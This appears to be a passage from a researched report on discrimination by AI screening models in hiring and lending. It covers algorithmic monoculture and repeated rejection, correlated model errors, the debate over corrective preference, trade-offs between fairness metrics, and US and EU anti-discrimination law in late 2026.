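Human discrimination varies widely between companies. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. With every company weighted equally, the average gap was about 5 percentage points in that fifth and 1.3 in the rest. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant whom one company treats badly may therefore get better treatment at another.

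A Black applicant could avoid the worst discrimination by applying elsewhere, but applicants do not know which companies discriminate most. The data were also consistent with no company favouring Black names, so a Black applicant could not expect to find an employer that made up for the discrimination at others.

If every employer used the same model, the applicants it rejected would lose even this partial escape. The objection applies to more than race and sex. Suppose a screening model marks down anyone who has worked in a garden centre, because the few such people in its training data happened to do badly. An employer that uses it misses some good applicants but arguably does not wrong them, since it does not owe applicants a well-designed test. If every employer uses the model, those people cannot get work anywhere, and an accidental pattern in the data does not justify such a broad exclusion.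 Even a criterion that helps employers may not justify shutting someone out of work entirely.

On this argument, preventing any single arbitrary criterion from deciding every application is more important than removing all such criteria. Employers could, for example, pick at random among several models that perform about equally well.

Employers can also make worse hiring decisions as a group when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each employer alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this mathematically. When employers evaluate candidates separately, one can spot a good candidate whom another has underrated.

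#### Do shared systems reject the same people?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure this repetition. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose three employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, 12.5% of people who apply to all three will be rejected by all three. If the employers use the same model and criteria, 50% will be, and the ratio is 4. This can happen even when the model has no racial gap.

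In their experiments, training several models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same underlying model raised it only in some cases, depending on how the researchers adapted that model to each task. They used models much older than today's chat models.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found repeated rejection in real hiring. They obtained about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics trained its models, which were not language models, to recognise people who played like an employer's existing staff.

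On average, the software recommended rejecting 41.8% of applicants for a position. If its decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would get four rejections, but 10% did. Among people who applied for ten positions, about one in 6,000 would get ten rejections, but 4% did. These comparisons are rough, because people who apply for ten jobs may choose more selective ones. Repeated rejection was still more common than expected even when the researchers based their expectation on each position's own rejection rate.

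They then examined the callbacks in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, where repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if employers decided independently. They conclude that the excess may be specific to centralised screening. The comparison does not establish this, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so recruiters working separately would also reject some of the same people repeatedly.

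When the researchers had 495 of the models assess 939 of the applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so repeated rejection did not mean that anyone was unemployable. But they estimate that a person would need to apply for 25 related positions to reduce the chance of being rejected for all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

#### Do language models agree too much?

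*Monocultural Biases* reports the closest test on language models. It counts a candidate as excluded if at least nine of ten models chose that person over the same rival less than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of candidates. It happened to 5.6% with the pre-trained models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

Much of this agreement may reflect good judgement. Post-trained models give more weight to qualifications, and a weaker candidate should usually lose to a stronger one, whoever decides. But qualifications cannot explain why the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates but only 14.5% of younger ones, because the two groups had the same qualifications.

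*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same errors, so an applicant who tries a second employer may not get an independent judgment, even if that employer uses a different model.

Models' biases are less alike than these results might suggest. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' overall choices by 0.38, but raised the correlation between their responses to race, sex and age by only 0.09. Racial gaps also vary between models and prompts, so if employers use different ones, an applicant whom one employer treats unfairly may be treated better by another. This is less likely if most employers rely on one vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues report that over 60% of America's hundred largest companies used HireVue's hiring algorithms in 2023. However, a vendor may build different models for different clients.

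The case for a stricter standard is therefore strongest for models that many employers share. For a single employer, the relevant comparison is with its own recruiters. A model with a 1-point gap would reduce discrimination at a company whose recruiters have a 5-point gap, but increase it at a company whose recruiters have none. For a widely shared model, someone also needs to measure how often the same people are rejected by every employer that uses it. An individual employer cannot see this, so *Monocultural Biases* recommends that regulators run standard audits across companies.

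### Should a model favour disadvantaged groups?

Many of the gaps in current models favour women or Black applicants, and people disagree about whether that is a fault. Gao and colleagues argue that a screening tool that favours any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. The rejected applicant has the same file as the successful one, and may have had no part in discrimination against others.

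Supporters of corrective preference reply that equal treatment leaves existing disadvantages in place. An applicant who has faced discrimination from several employers may have a weaker résumé than an equally able applicant who has not. A small preference for the first applicant could then bring the decision closer to one based on ability.

Tamkin and colleagues do not take a side. They note that policies and attitudes differ around the world, and they see their role as providing tools. Their instructions against bias are meant to act as a "dial" that controls how much a model favours each group, and they leave the setting to others, including companies, governments and non-profit organisations. But such instructions have proved unreliable in realistic prompts, so even a society that agreed on the right setting might be unable to achieve it this way.

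The preferences in current models also make a poor corrective policy. Post-trained models tend to favour women, but employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues contacted women as often as men. These models also tend to penalise disabled candidates, who already face discrimination from people. Someone who supports corrective preference would presumably want it to be deliberate and to help the groups that need it.

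### Why a lender cannot satisfy every group standard

People who agree that a model should treat groups equally still have to decide what should be equal. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In Group A, 80% would repay it, and in Group B, 50% would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90% of the people who would repay (the true-positive rate) and 20% of those who would not (the false-positive rate).

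| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 500 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, would not repay | 40 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

The model approves reliable borrowers at the same rate in both groups, and the same is true of unreliable borrowers. Yet approved applicants in Group A repay more often than those in the other group. The approval rates also fail the four-fifths rule, since 55 divided by 76 is 0.72, which is below 0.8.

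If *r* is a group's repayment rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of approved applicants who repay, called precision, is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, precision is higher in the group with the higher *r*, unless the model never approves a bad loan. In that case *f* is zero and precision is 100% for both groups.

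The lender can make another measure equal, but each option has a drawback. To reach 95% precision in Group B while still approving 90% of its reliable borrowers, the lender would have to cut that group's false-positive rate from 20% to 5%. This would take better information about Group B, because with the same information a stricter cutoff would also refuse more people who would have repaid. If the lender instead approved 76% of each group, it would lend to 760 people in Group B, of whom at most 500, or 66%, would repay.

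Rozado describes a conflict between equal false-positive rates and equal precision. But a lender can sometimes make both equal by letting the true-positive rates differ. It then refuses a larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in the other.

The choice of standard depends on whom it should protect. Equal true-positive rates give reliable borrowers in both groups the same chance of approval. Equal precision makes an approval equally informative about repayment in both groups, and equal approval rates give both groups the same access to credit. A correspondence experiment cannot settle the choice, because the model in the example may not respond to group membership at all.

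### What the law requires in late 2026

American federal law forbids discrimination in employment, credit and housing, with a separate list of protected characteristics for each. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment statute, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws protect disabled workers and those aged 40 or over.

The ban on disparate treatment protects everyone, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court ruled that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs. An employer whose model favours Black or female applicants could therefore face a claim from a White or male applicant. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, which could limit how they use a dial like the one Tamkin and colleagues propose.

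It is less clear what an applicant would have to prove about a model. Kline and colleagues note that a plaintiff does not need explicit evidence of intent, because courts can infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment. They doubt that a correspondence experiment would always win a case by itself, though it could help investigators find other evidence.

The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give these cases low priority. But a president cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII has explicitly covered disparate impact since 1991. Workers can still sue, and the Workday case is continuing.

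A disparate-impact analysis can give different results for a vendor's whole business and for individual jobs. Across all the positions that pymetrics screened, its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, but when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined each position, they found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 against Black applicants in 10.6% of them. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. American guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so there could be a legal problem even when the vendor's overall figure passes.

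Some states have their own rules in addition to New York City's audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell workers when they use it in employment decisions. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems.

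The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements, but the main ones do not apply yet. It classifies systems as high-risk if they select job applicants, assess people's credit, decide who qualifies for public benefits or triage emergency patients. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The act does not limit how much a system's results may differ between groups.

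These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed above, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, European equality laws still apply to decisions made with AI.

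#### Where the law protects political opinion

The law protects political opinion much less consistently. Title VII and the main federal laws on credit and housing do not mention it. In many states, a private employer could probably use a model with Claude v1's preference for Democrats without breaking discrimination law, unless the preference also disadvantaged a protected group.

The First Amendment generally prevents government employers from hiring by party, except for jobs where political loyalty is relevant to the work. Some state and local laws also restrict private employers. The District of Columbia prohibits discrimination by political affiliation, and New York State protects lawful political activity outside work.

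The main EU directive on equal treatment at work covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but does not name political opinion. Belgium, the Netherlands and Northern Ireland protect political opinion in employment, so an audit that covers only the characteristics in Title VII could miss discrimination that is illegal there. Huijzer and Chen's tests with the Dutch employment agency did not vary applicants' politics.

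### When a good score is not enough

A model could meet the legal requirements and still be unsuitable for the decision. Tamkin and colleagues state that a good result on their test is not enough to justify using a model for high-risk decisions. The test uses one-paragraph descriptions, while a real decision may involve a full résumé, medical records or a conversation. It also does not cover how people respond to a model's advice, and the researchers do not consider human review a sufficient safeguard by itself.

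Tamkin and colleagues also argue that a model has to perform the task well in realistic conditions. A lender would need to know whether the model can predict repayment, and a hospital whether it can recognise an emergency. Even if a model performs well, they want governments and societies, not just individual firms, to influence whether it is used for high-stakes decisions.
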